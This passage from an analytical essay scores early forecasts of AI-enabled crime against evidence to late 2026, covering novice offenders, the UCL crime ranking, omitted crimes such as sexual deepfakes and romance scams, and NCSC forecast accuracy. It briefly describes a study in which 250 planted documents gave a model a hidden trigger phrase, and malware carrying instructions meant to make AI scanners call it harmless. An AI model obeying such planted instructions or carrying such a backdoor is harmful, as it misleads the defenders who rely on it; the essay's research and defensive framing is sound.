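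If a growing number of newcomers were committing cybercrime, reports would probably have risen faster after the release. In Luu and Samuel's main model, weekly reports of cryptocurrency scams did rise faster, with the average increase from one week to the next growing by about ten reports. When they controlled for the price of Bitcoin and for the similarity between one week's reports and the next, the initial jump remained statistically significant but the faster growth did not (p = 0.26). Their data also end in October 2023, when chatbots could write code but do little to carry out a break-in.

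### Offenders who relied on AI

A few individual cases are better evidence about skill than any of these counts. The Anthropic report that described the extortion of 17 organisations in 2025 also covered a ransomware seller based in the United Kingdom. The seller used Claude to build several versions of the ransomware and offered them to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller couldn't have written or fixed the essential parts, such as the encryption, without Claude's help.

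In October 2024 a court in Tokyo gave a 25-year-old man a suspended prison sentence for creating malware with the help of AI chatbots. He had no background in IT and had hoped to make money from ransomware, but nobody reported any damage from his program. A few months later, Japanese police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16. They suspected the boys of using ChatGPT to help write a program that logged in to the phone company Rakuten Mobile with stolen passwords and opened lines they could resell. Their age doesn't prove they lacked skill, since some teenagers are very good programmers.

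In the largest case, which Amazon reported in February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker with limited technical ability used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker relied on exposed login pages and weak passwords, and moved on when a target was better defended. An attacker with ordinary scanning tools could have found many of the same weaknesses, but AI apparently let someone with little skill work at a scale that would once have taken a team.

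These cases show that AI has enabled some people to make or do things they couldn't have managed alone, but they are weaker evidence that AI enabled the crimes. The British seller's customers could already buy ransomware from someone else, and the man in Tokyo built a tool but didn't extort anyone.

### Whether newcomers would show up on forums

Beginners who succeed with AI may be the ones researchers are least likely to see, because someone who can ask a chatbot has less need to ask a forum. Hughes and colleagues reply that if beginners were succeeding, others would be selling them AI tools and guides, and the forums show little of this. Their own findings weaken that reply. When forum users asked for AI bots to browse online marketplaces, others told them to use a mainstream company's agent instead, and no market formed because an ordinary subscription was enough.

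Threads about using AI to write articles peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues take as a sign that the method had started to work and people no longer needed to discuss it. If so, a lack of discussion about AI hacking might also mean that it works. But users reported successes with AI articles before those threads declined, and the researchers found no similar phase for hacking tools.

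Forum users complained of falling traffic and an ageing membership. Beginners may have moved to Telegram, Discord or a chatbot, or there may be fewer of them. A count of beginners' questions from before and after 2022 would be useful evidence, but arrest records that noted offenders' earlier experience would be better.

Striking cases, by contrast, can make new offenders seem more common than they are. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 had turned to hacking for the first time, there would have been 800 new offenders. They would be enough to supply news stories for years, but could easily go unnoticed among 100 million forum posts. The forum studies and the criminal cases are therefore consistent with each other. Together they suggest that a mass influx through public forums was unlikely up to mid-2026, though hundreds or even thousands of newcomers could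 have started elsewhere.

### Ability, entry and catching up

The claim about ability is probably true. Novices matched experts at one difficult skill, an agent working alone outscored the average experienced tester without AI, and a few offenders built working tools they couldn't have built unaided. Brundage and colleagues wrote about who would be able to attack, so this was their clearest prediction. Nobody knows how much of a real attack a complete beginner can now carry out, and the answer probably changed during 2026.

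The evidence doesn't yet show that many more beginners have taken up cybercrime. The forum studies found no sign of it, and Luu and Samuel's figures can't distinguish new offenders from existing ones who commit more crimes. The prediction hasn't been disproved, because the forecasters set no deadline and the best data end before free attack frameworks spread. Brundage and colleagues also expected existing attackers to attack more often, and the evidence for that is stronger so far.

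Beginners gained more than experts in the reverse engineering experiment, but on the forums skilled people benefited most. This is probably because an experiment gives participants a goal and a target, and they don't have to sell anything, launder money or avoid arrest. Criminals have to manage all of that themselves, and experience helps with most of it. For actual crime, the claim that AI helps beginners most looks wrong up to mid-2026. This is also the conclusion most likely to need revising, because an agent that can choose its own targets and recover from its own mistakes replaces much of the experts' knowledge.

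## Crimes ranked too high and crimes left off the lists

The UCL delegates' ranking is the only early forecast that compares a wide range of AI crimes with one another, so it is worth checking item by item. The organisers' article gives the number of crimes as 18 but describes 20: six of high concern, eight of medium and six of low. University College London's press release *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) and Greatrix's *AI enabled future crime* (2020) also give the number as 20.

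### The ranking, item by item

In the table below, "common" means authorities or researchers report repeated use by many separate offenders. "Documented" means at least one credible case, and "not seen" means no publicly known case. A crime marked "not seen" does not yet count as a wrong prediction, because the delegates looked ahead to 2034.

The evidence for several items is new. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes fraud networks that use generative AI to personalise their stories on a vast scale and to impersonate bank helpdesks and police officers. By May 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found more than 1,200 news sites written largely by AI, though many were run for advertising money rather than political influence.

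Lower down the list, Hughes and colleagues found that AI had its main effect on forms of cybercrime that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search rankings. The Transparency Company, which looks for fake reviews, examined 73 million online reviews in 2024 and judged that AI had written all or part of 2.3 million, though some of these may have come from real customers who wanted help with their writing. In 2025 the security company Check Point found malware containing instructions for AI scanners to report it as harmless, but the trick failed when Check Point tested it.

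| Crime | UCL tier | By December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | High | Common | Thefts of up to $35 million; Europol's account of impersonation |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Not seen | Attackers still drive themselves |
| Tailored phishing | High | Common | Europol's account of personalised fraud, though nobody has a good count |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | Documented | False orders sent dozens of Moscow taxis to one place in 2022 |
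| Large-scale blackmail | High | Documented | An extortionist used Claude against at least 17 organisations |
| AI-written fake news | High | Common | NewsGuard's count of sites |
| Criminal use of military robots | Medium | Not seen | No known case |
| Snake oil (fraudulent AI products) | Medium | Common | Cases brought by American regulators and prosecutors |
| Data poisoning | Medium | Documented | Propaganda sites apparently aimed at chatbots |
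| Learning-based cyberattacks | Medium | Common | Artex and similar tools, since autumn 2026 |
| Autonomous attack drones | Medium | Not seen | Drug cartels use drones, but people fly them |
| Online eviction (shutting a person out of online services) | Medium | Not seen | People make mass false complaints without AI |
| Tricking face recognition | Medium | Common | Loan, tax and password frauds; forgery kits on sale |
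| Market bombing (trading designed to cause a crash) | Medium | Not seen | No known case |
| Bias exploitation (gaming search and recommendation systems) | Low | Common | Hughes and colleagues' forum study |
| Burglar bots | Low | Not seen | No known case |
| Evading AI detection | Low | Documented | The malware Check Point found |
| AI-written fake reviews | Low | Common | The Transparency Company's estimate |
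| AI-assisted stalking | Low | Documented | A Massachusetts man's use of chatbots |
| Forgery of art or music | Low | Documented | Fake Frank Ocean songs sold to fans in 2023 |

The results by tier are as follows:

| Tier | Common | Documented | Not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (6) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Medium (8) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Low (6) | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Five of the six crimes in the top tier have appeared, but so have five of the six in the bottom tier. Among the 36 possible pairs of a top-tier and a bottom-tier crime, the top-tier crime has become more established in 14, the bottom-tier crime in nine, and the other 13 are ties. That small lead depends on a debatable verdict about tailored phishing. Nobody has counted the tailored messages, and if the crime therefore counted only as "documented", the two tiers would have identical results.

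This is a harsh test, because the delegates ranked crimes by severity as well as likelihood. Their ranking was a poor guide to which crimes would happen, but a reasonable guide to how bad a crime would be if it did. Impersonation has led to some of the largest known thefts, while a fake restaurant review does little damage.

Whether a crime requires a robot, a drone or a driverless vehicle would have been a much simpler and better predictor of which crimes have been seen. None of the four crimes that require one has been seen, while 14 of the other 16 have. The organisers noticed the difference, writing that AI was better suited to bank fraud than to a pub brawl. But they thought this offered little protection because so much of life depends on computers, and the delegates still put a crime involving driverless vehicles in the top tier.

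### Driverless vehicles and blackmail

Terrorists drove vehicles into crowds in Nice, Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York in 2016 and 2017. The delegates feared that driverless vehicles would let one person carry out several such attacks without recruiting drivers. They thought the attacks would be fairly easy to stop with barriers cities already used, which lowered the crime's score. It reached the top tier only because they rated it highly achievable, although nobody could yet buy a fully driverless car and an attacker would have to override its safety systems.

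The delegates seem to have given too little weight to how easy it already was to attack people with an ordinary vehicle. A terrorist who is willing to die or go to prison doesn't need a driverless car. The man who killed 14 people in New Orleans on 1 January 2025 drove a rented pickup truck. Driverless taxis now operate in several American and Chinese cities, so an attack with a driverless car is more feasible than it was in 2019, but it would still take more skill than renting a truck.

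The delegates reasoned that the effort of finding secrets held blackmailers back, and that AI could search many people's emails, browsing histories and social media for weak points, then write each person a threat. The extortionist who used Claude in 2025 came close to this, but targeted a small number of organisations rather than thousands of people.

Blackmail of individuals has grown by a different route. Many offenders trick a child into sending a sexual picture, so they don't need to search for a secret. Europol cites a rise in reports of offenders using sexual images to demand money from children, from 13,842 in the first half of 2024 to 23,593 in the first half of 2025. The reports went to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation. In the UK, reports of sexual extortion from under-18s had passed the 2025 total by October 2026, and 95% involved boys, according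 to *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* (2026) by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery. Neither set of figures measures how often offenders used AI.

AI can also remove the need for a real explicit picture. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* (Lawal and Jones, 2025) describes offenders who turn a child's innocent photo into a convincing explicit fake and use it for blackmail. The UCL organisers did mention that AI could fabricate evidence, and they were also right that victims' reluctance to come forward would make blackmail hard to stop.

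### Snake oil, data poisoning and the bottom tier

The delegates called the sale of fraudulent AI products "snake oil" and rated it extremely achievable, since the product doesn't have to work. They kept it out of the top tier partly because they expected education and careful checks by buyers to defeat it, which has not happened so far. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission announced five cases over deceptive AI claims or services, including one against a business that promised people income from "AI-powered" online shops. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines did so by hand. Criminals have been victims too, since some of the chatbots sold for criminal use were renamed ordinary models.

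Buyers were easier to fool after 2022 because real AI had become so impressive. In 2019, a claim that software could run a shop by itself would have sounded unlikely to many people. The delegates recognised that snake oil depends on public belief in AI, but they seem not to have considered that this belief would grow faster than people's ability to check claims about it.

Data poisoning means corrupting the data used to train an AI system. The delegates doubted it was achievable, because trusted sources of data are hard to alter and many people watch them. That argument is weaker for large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text from the open web, where anyone can publish. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained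 a chosen phrase. The number of documents needed hardly changed with the size of the model.

That was a proof of concept. The nearest real case is a pro-Russian network called Pravda, which published millions of articles that few people read. NewsGuard concluded that the network was trying to influence chatbots, and found that chatbots often repeated its false claims. But a chatbot may find these articles through web search rather than learn from them in training, so calling data poisoning "documented" overstates the evidence.

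The delegates ranked forgery as the least worrying crime because AI could not produce a physical painting that would fool an auction house. But their definition of forgery also included music, which AI can produce without making a physical object. In 2023 someone sold fans of the singer Frank Ocean several AI-made songs as leaked recordings for about 13,000 Canadian dollars. The low rank is still defensible because the sums are small.

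The low rank for stalking is harder to defend. The delegates knew stalking was extremely damaging but, as Greatrix explains, they rated it low because it "could not operate at scale". A Massachusetts man who pleaded guilty in 2025 gave chatbots a woman's personal details and had them pose as her and invite strangers to her home. The case had one main victim, but AI let her stalker hold conversations with any number of strangers without being present.

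### Sexual deepfakes and abuse imagery

Neither the UCL list of 20 crimes nor the 19 scenarios by Brundage and colleagues included making sexual images of real people without their consent, although this was already the main use of deepfakes. In 2019 Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were non-consensual pornography. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol did recognise the danger to individuals in 2020, when they listed harassing or humiliating people online among the possible uses of deepfakes.

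Sexual deepfakes once took some technical skill, but general-purpose tools have made them much easier to produce. Hughes and colleagues give the example of Grok, the AI system built into the social network X. In early 2026, users made sexualised images of real people with Grok's image generator. It had few restrictions on sexual content, so users didn't have to adapt a model themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Some of those images may have shown invented or consenting people, so this is not a count of victims.

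The IWF has the most careful figures on AI-made sexual abuse images of children. Its analysts first saw such imagery in spring 2023, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). In 2025 they assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, and 65% of the 2025 videos fell into the most severe category under UK law. Girls made up 97% of the children shown in the illegal AI images.

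The increase has continued. The IWF found 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The monthly rate was about 2.8 times that of 2025.

These numbers are still small compared with the total. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154% in a year* (2026) gives 491 IWF reports containing realistic AI imagery in 2025, up from 193. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds that year, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), so about 0.16% of them contained realistic AI imagery. The share of images could be different, because one report can cover a single picture or a large collection.

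The true share is probably higher. IWF analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they already know the victim from earlier photographs, so they may mistake some AI images for real ones. Synthetic images can also harm real children, because offenders train models on photographs of actual abuse and make fakes of children they know. In the first half of 2026, UK children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of these images may have been made with ordinary image editing.

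Some offenders also sell this material. Operation Cumberland concerned a man who sold subscriptions to AI-made abuse imagery. Europol says the operation identified 273 suspects and led to 25 arrests, and that a community of about 1,500 members exchanged advice on producing the images and avoiding detection. The UCL organisers had expected offenders to share and sell methods that worked for digital crimes, and this crime developed in much that way.

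### Romance and investment scams run with chatbots

A romance scammer invents a person and spends weeks building a relationship with the victim before asking for money, often for a fake investment. The UCL list doesn't include this crime. Its impersonation entry is about imitating real people, and its phishing entry is about messages that appear to come from someone the victim already trusts. Brundage and colleagues came closer in 2018, when they wrote that convincing chatbots might win people's trust through longer conversations.

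In a workshop that Lawal and Jones describe, participants reported that romance scammers used language models to write emotional messages, compare different phrasings and talk to several victims at once in different languages. Europol reports that fraud centres use AI to write scripts for call operators, and use voice bots to screen potential victims before a person takes over.

Chatbots could help fraudsters more by screening targets than by persuading them. Suppose a fraud centre contacts 1,000 people, 20 of whom will pay, and a worker needs two hours of conversation to learn whether someone is likely to pay. Finding the 20 takes 2,000 hours. If a bot holds the early conversations and passes on the 100 people most likely to pay, including all 20 who will, the staff need only 200 hours. They then find ten times as many payers per hour, even if the bot is no more persuasive than they are.

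An AI agent may be more persuasive than a person. In a small trial that Gilad Gressel and others published in 2025, participants chatted for a week with a person and with an AI agent, without knowing that one was a machine. At the end, 46% installed a harmless app when the AI asked them to, compared with 18% when the person asked. Installing an app is a much smaller step than sending one's savings to a stranger, so the gap might be different in a real scam.

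The losses are uncertain, because the FBI's AI-related figures for investment fraud and romance scams don't show how many of the scammers used a chatbot. Burton (2025) judged in *AI and Serious Online Crime* that criminal use of AI was still at an early stage but accelerating, particularly in financial crime, child abuse material, phishing and romance scams. The UCL delegates had put phishing and several kinds of financial crime on their list, but not child abuse material or romance scams.

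### Fake job applicants

Some fraudsters use AI to get hired for remote jobs. They apply under a stolen or invented identity, use a face-swapping program or a chatbot to get through the interview, and then collect a salary or steal the employer's data. Many of those caught worked for North Korea, which uses the wages to fund its government.

In June 2022 the FBI warned that it was receiving more complaints about job applicants who used deepfakes and stolen identities, so it was reporting a crime already under way rather than forecasting one. CrowdStrike, which sells security services, said in August 2025 that North Korean workers had infiltrated more than 320 companies in the previous 12 months, over three times as many as the year before. Anthropic reported the same month that North Korean workers had used Claude to pass technical tests and then do the job. It judged that they could not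 otherwise have written code or communicated professionally in English.

Applicants who are not working for any government also cheat. In a 2025 survey of 3,000 job seekers by the research company Gartner, 6% admitted to interview fraud, either posing as someone else or having someone else pose as them. Neither requires AI. Gartner also predicted that one in four candidate profiles worldwide would be fake by 2028. Unlike most of the forecasts from before 2023, this one has a number and a date, but scoring it will require an agreed definition of "fake".

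None of the early lists included this crime, though the 2020 list of deepfake uses came close by including false online identities. Leaving it out is easier to excuse than leaving out sexual deepfakes, because the opportunity came from changes in how people worked as much as from changes in AI. In 2018 and 2019 most employers met applicants in person, and few forecasters of AI crime could have known that a pandemic would make remote hiring normal.

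### Why the delegates preferred crimes that scale

The UCL organisers noticed that delegates had usually rated severe harm to one person below harm to large numbers of people or to society, even when the wider harm was smaller or poorly defined. They also knew that the news had shaped the discussions, and warned that some of the concerns might prove "transient or parochial". Driverless vehicles and fake news fit both patterns, since each threatened many people and was in the news.

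A preference for threats that scale is sensible for a police force with limited staff. The delegates went wrong in how they pictured scale. The total harm from a type of crime is roughly

total harm = number of offenders × victims per offender × harm per victim

The delegates focused on how many people one criminal could reach with AI, as in phishing or blackmail. Sexual deepfakes grew mainly because more people made them. If 10,000 teenagers each make a fake image of one classmate, there are 10,000 victims even though each offender targeted only one. Stalking can also have many victims in this way, but the delegates ranked it near the bottom because each offender concentrates on one person.

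This mistake was avoidable, because the organisers had written about how easily criminals could copy, share and sell digital methods. A method that anyone can copy increases the number of offenders, even if each has only one victim.

### Whether a security workshop should have covered sexual abuse

Buchanan and colleagues can't be faulted for leaving out sexual abuse, because they wrote only about attacks on computer networks. Brundage and colleagues also have a fairly good defense, since they limited themselves to digital, physical and political security and could reasonably leave sexual abuse to specialists in that field. Their workshop also took place in February 2017, several months before sexual deepfakes first attracted attention on Reddit. But their paper appeared in February 2018, after journalists had reported on those videos, and it included a scenario about faked videos of politicians.

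The reply does not hold for the UCL workshop, because its organisers encouraged a broad view of crime and allowed acts that were not yet illegal. Fake content was one of the workshop's four themes. The organisers named sexual gratification and revenge among criminals' possible motives, and their entry on stalking also covered domestic abuse and coercive relationships. The National Crime Agency, which leads the UK's police work against online child sexual abuse, took part.

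The omission looks more obvious in hindsight than it was, and any list of 20 crimes will leave something out, but the delegates only had to notice a crime that already existed. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had discussed sexual deepfakes at length in a paper they released in July 2018, seven months before the workshop. Deeptrace's count came out after the workshop, but ten months before the organisers published their article.

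## How far to trust security experts on AI risk

The early forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so we can't tell from their record whether security experts are overconfident or underconfident. Some later official forecasts can be scored, at least in principle, because they use probability words with fixed meanings. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published one in January 2024, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which looked two years ahead, and another in May 2025, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. Both draw on classified intelligence as well as public sources.

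### Scoring the NCSC

British intelligence analysts share a scale of seven terms called the probability yardstick. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* gives an approximate range for each term. A Brier score needs a single number, so the last column gives the midpoint of each range.

| Term | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | 2.5% |
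| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 15% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 45% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 65% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | 97.5% |

The probability scale defines terms like "likely", but readers who don't know the scale could still misread "realistic possibility", which means slightly less than an even chance.

The two assessments contain dozens of judgements. These six are among the more specific:

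| Published | Judgement | Term | By December 2026 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years | Almost certain | Borne out | 0.0006 |
| 2024 | Attackers achieve "more advanced uses" of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | Borne out, since no such case is known | 0.0900 |
| 2024 | AI helps criminals gain access and so adds to the ransomware threat within two years | Likely | Open | – |
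| 2024 | Any help with malware and similar work goes only to attackers who are already capable | Highly likely | Not borne out, if read literally | 0.7225 |
| 2025 | AI tools give a wider range of attackers access to the means of breaking in, by 2027 | Highly likely | Borne out by Artex and similar tools | 0.0225 |
| 2025 | Attackers develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Open | – |

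The average for the four settled judgements is

(0.0006 + 0.0900 + 0.7225 + 0.0225) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.21,

which is barely better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But most of the error comes from one judgement, about who would get help with malware. Read literally, it was wrong, because AI helped the man in Tokyo and the British ransomware seller to write malware they couldn't have written alone. If the NCSC only meant that skilled attackers would get most of the benefit, the forum studies support it, and the average falls to 0.03. The NCSC's own summary table makes the meaning harder to settle, because it forecast "moderate uplift" in malware and exploits for novices but "minimal uplift" for organised crime groups.

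The period for the ransomware judgement has ended, but nobody has data good enough to settle it. The judgement about automated attacks is also unsettled, because the NCSC didn't define "advanced" and it isn't clear whether "to 2027" means the beginning or the end of that year. The attacks of autumn 2026 ran largely by themselves, but most of them exploited familiar weaknesses. If a strict judge decided that advanced automated attacks had already happened, the average score for five judgements would be 0.27, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

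Four settled judgements are far too few to show whether the NCSC is well calibrated, and a different choice of judgements would give a different score. Some were also easy. The NCSC predicted that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks when, by its own account, attackers of every kind were already using AI. It didn't say how large the increase would be, so almost any increase would make the prediction correct. A forecaster can score well without much insight by mostly predicting that a growing problem will keep growing, and only three of the probability terms in the two assessments are lower than "realistic possibility".

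The NCSC is also one of the main sources of evidence that its own forecast was right. Its *Annual Review 2024* (2024) said that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. Its press release *Risk facing UK widely underestimated, cyber chief to warn* made the same claim in almost the same words as the forecast, which it cited in the next sentence. The NCSC may well have had secret evidence, but outsiders can't tell whether these statements report a new observation or repeat the old prediction in the present tense.

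The NCSC also qualified each assessment. In 2024 it assumed there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning AI with a very large effect on society. In 2025 it wrote that "Technical surprise is likely." These qualifications were sensible, but the NCSC could use them to excuse nearly any wrong forecast.

### Practised forecasters and subject experts

If security experts are unreliable, one alternative is to ask people who are good at forecasting in general. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and subject experts underestimated AI on four questions about test results, superforecasters more than subject experts. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and subject experts gave them 24.6%, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

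Experts may have forecast AI progress more accurately because they are more optimistic about the technology they work on, rather than because they understood AI better. That optimism improves their score only when progress is fast. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in green technology, and there they were further from the truth. They forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

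Both did far better than educated members of the public. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat a simple extension of the trend. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey of AI researchers, cites a similar result from a long-term study in which experts predicted political outcomes less well than crude statistical extrapolation.

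Some forecasters learn from their mistakes. Sarma and colleagues describe a forecasting experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

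People who expect rapid progress can underestimate it too. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviews the predictions that 421 people made for 2025. Most said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for one test of difficult mathematics and one of machine learning research. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, they expected the best score to rise from 35% to 62% by the end of the year, but it reached 82%. Some had thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would invite scrutiny.

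The experts' timing has been poor in mathematics as well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. Giving 60% to something that happens is not a bad forecast, but if the experts had spread it evenly over the 15 years, they would have given only about 4% to the first year.

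### Forecasting attacks and losses

Predicting attacks differs from predicting test scores because dramatic attacks are rare. *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck, 2023) describes 18 months of public forecasting about cybersecurity on Metaculus. Of the 31 yes-or-no questions with a clear answer, 30 turned out "no", and the crowd leaned the right way on 28. Someone who knew nothing about security and always answered "no" would have been right on 30, with a Brier score of 0.03.

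The crowd was less accurate than usual for Metaculus when predicting a number or a date, though this result rests on only five questions. The organisers couldn't settle some others because security companies had stopped publishing the necessary figures. Proofpoint, for example, no longer reported the share of organisations that had suffered at least ten successful phishing attacks.

In December 2025, the research organisation RAND asked forecasters whether an AI-enabled attack by a state would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in any G20 country before July 2026. A two-hour outage would count, but spying without disruption would not. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), the final estimate from 67 forecasters was 4%, and no such attack occurred. The final estimate is little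 evidence of the forecasters' skill, because it was recorded when the question closed and almost no time was left for an attack.

Two studies led by SaferAI, which researches AI risk, asked security experts for numerical estimates. For the pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the organisers invited 20 experts to a two-hour workshop, and seven answered every question. The organisers told them to assume that a criminal group without AI had a 25% chance of creating and deploying working malware. The experts estimated that the AI models of the time would raise this to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks in Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. They disagreed widely, and the organisers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. By the end of that year, the top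 Cybench score was 82%, which suggests that models were close to the second case.

The larger study used a Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 security experts, and nine took part, all considering the same ransomware scenario. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, varied much more than their estimates of the chance that a step would succeed. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%, but the result also fits the earlier record, in which forecasts of size were scarce and poor. One expert's estimate was only a third of the figure the organisers had supplied for attacks without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked.

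Murray and his co-authors also modelled eight other scenarios, and found that the AI of the time raised the risk in seven of the nine in total. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates for all nine by playing five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values, so this is weaker expert evidence than it may appear. In these estimates, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Murray and his co-authors advised against using the exact numbers for decisions.

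Forecasts of total losses will be easier to check. In May and June 2026, the panel that Murphy and colleagues had described forecast how much Americans would report losing to cybercrime, among other questions about harm from AI. The table gives the median expert's forecasts in billions of dollars, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The last column extends the trend from 2022 to 2025, when losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion to $20.9 billion, or about 27% a year.

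| Year | Experts, if AI progress is slow | Experts, if AI progress is rapid | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25 | 31 | 26 |
| 2028 | 35 | 50 | 42 |
| 2031 | 46 | 70 | 86 |

For 2031, the trend is higher than the experts' median forecast even with rapid AI progress, so they expected the growth of losses to slow whether AI progress was slow or rapid. They may be right, since few things grow by 27% a year for long, but individual forecasters have a poor record against simple trends. The comparison will test only their view of cybercrime as a whole, because the totals include losses unrelated to AI. Each forecast also assumes either slow or rapid AI progress through 2030, so the forecasts for 2026 can't be scored cleanly until somebody decides which happened.

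### Why the forecasts went wrong

One explanation is that security experts knew how criminals make money but misjudged how fast AI would improve, while AI researchers understood AI's progress better but knew less about crime. For example, Buchanan and colleagues were right about what attackers needed in 2020 but didn't foresee a model that could run ordinary hacking tools. The NCSC made a similar mistake in January 2024, when it wrote that training AI on good data would "remain crucial" for using it effectively in attacks, because the attackers of 2025 didn't need to train anything. By May 2025 the NCSC did expect most groups to repurpose existing models, but it still thought that only highly capable states could realise AI's full potential in advanced operations.

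Brundage and colleagues fit the other half of the explanation, since they judged the technology well but expected attacks that used machine learning "soon". The forecasters in Epoch AI's review also did better on test scores than on events in the wider world. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. But people close to AI don't always exaggerate its effects. The same forecasters expected three leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also underestimated scores on Cybench, despite their closeness to the technology. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of forecasts, and AI researchers seem to misjudge the pace of progress less badly than others, but still not to judge it well.

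Another explanation is that companies exaggerate threats because they sell defences. Cylance overstated the results of its own survey, the withdrawn 80% figure had two authors from a security company, and Semperis published the ambiguous 84%. Trade coverage can add to the exaggeration. When DCNN Magazine reported the NCSC's 2025 assessment, it left out the probability words and wrote that AI "significantly lowers the barrier to entry" for cybercrime. The NCSC had forecast that novices would gain "from a low base". The article then quoted an executive at Absolute Security, who said that 54% of security chiefs felt unready for AI-enabled threats.

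Commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, because organisations with nothing to sell also prefer the stronger wording. The NCSC judged it "likely" that AI would add to the ransomware threat, which on its scale leaves a 25–45% chance that it would not. Yet it headlined its press release *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI* (2024). Commercial interest also doesn't explain why forecasters missed or played down some threats, such as sexual deepfakes. To measure its effect, researchers would have to ask the same questions of experts who sell defences and experts who don't, then compare the two groups' accuracy. Nobody appears to have done this for AI crime.

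Forecasters have also mistaken demonstrations of an attack for evidence that criminals use it. Hughes and colleagues argue that what experienced researchers achieve in a well-funded laboratory is a poor guide to what criminals will do. They compare such work with Rowhammer, a technique that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring parts of it, which researchers have studied closely and criminals largely ignore. Criminals also ignored DeepLocker. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol treated researchers' experiments as proof of what criminals were doing. This explanation of forecasters' errors has the most direct support, because anyone can compare the date of a demonstration with the date of the first crime. But it is becoming a weaker reason for calm, because attackers were misusing Artex, which takes far less expertise than DeepLocker, within about a month of its release.

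### The argument for deference

Most people who have to act on warnings about AI can't check the reasoning behind them. A hospital manager or a legislator has to decide whether to accept the experts' judgement on trust.

The experts' record supports some deference, because they were usually right about the direction of change and often about the mechanism. Brundage and colleagues explained in 2018 why cheaper labour would widen the range of victims and why it would be hard to stop tools from spreading, and both arguments have held up well. Experts also agree about the near future. A consultation by the American National Academies, *AI will elevate near-term cybersecurity risks*, concluded in 2026 that AI would probably favour attackers at first. Martin reports that the NCSC's David Chismon has said much the same, on the grounds that automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.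 There is also no obviously better group to ask. Superforecasters were no more accurate than subject experts in the tournament, and the public was much less accurate than either.

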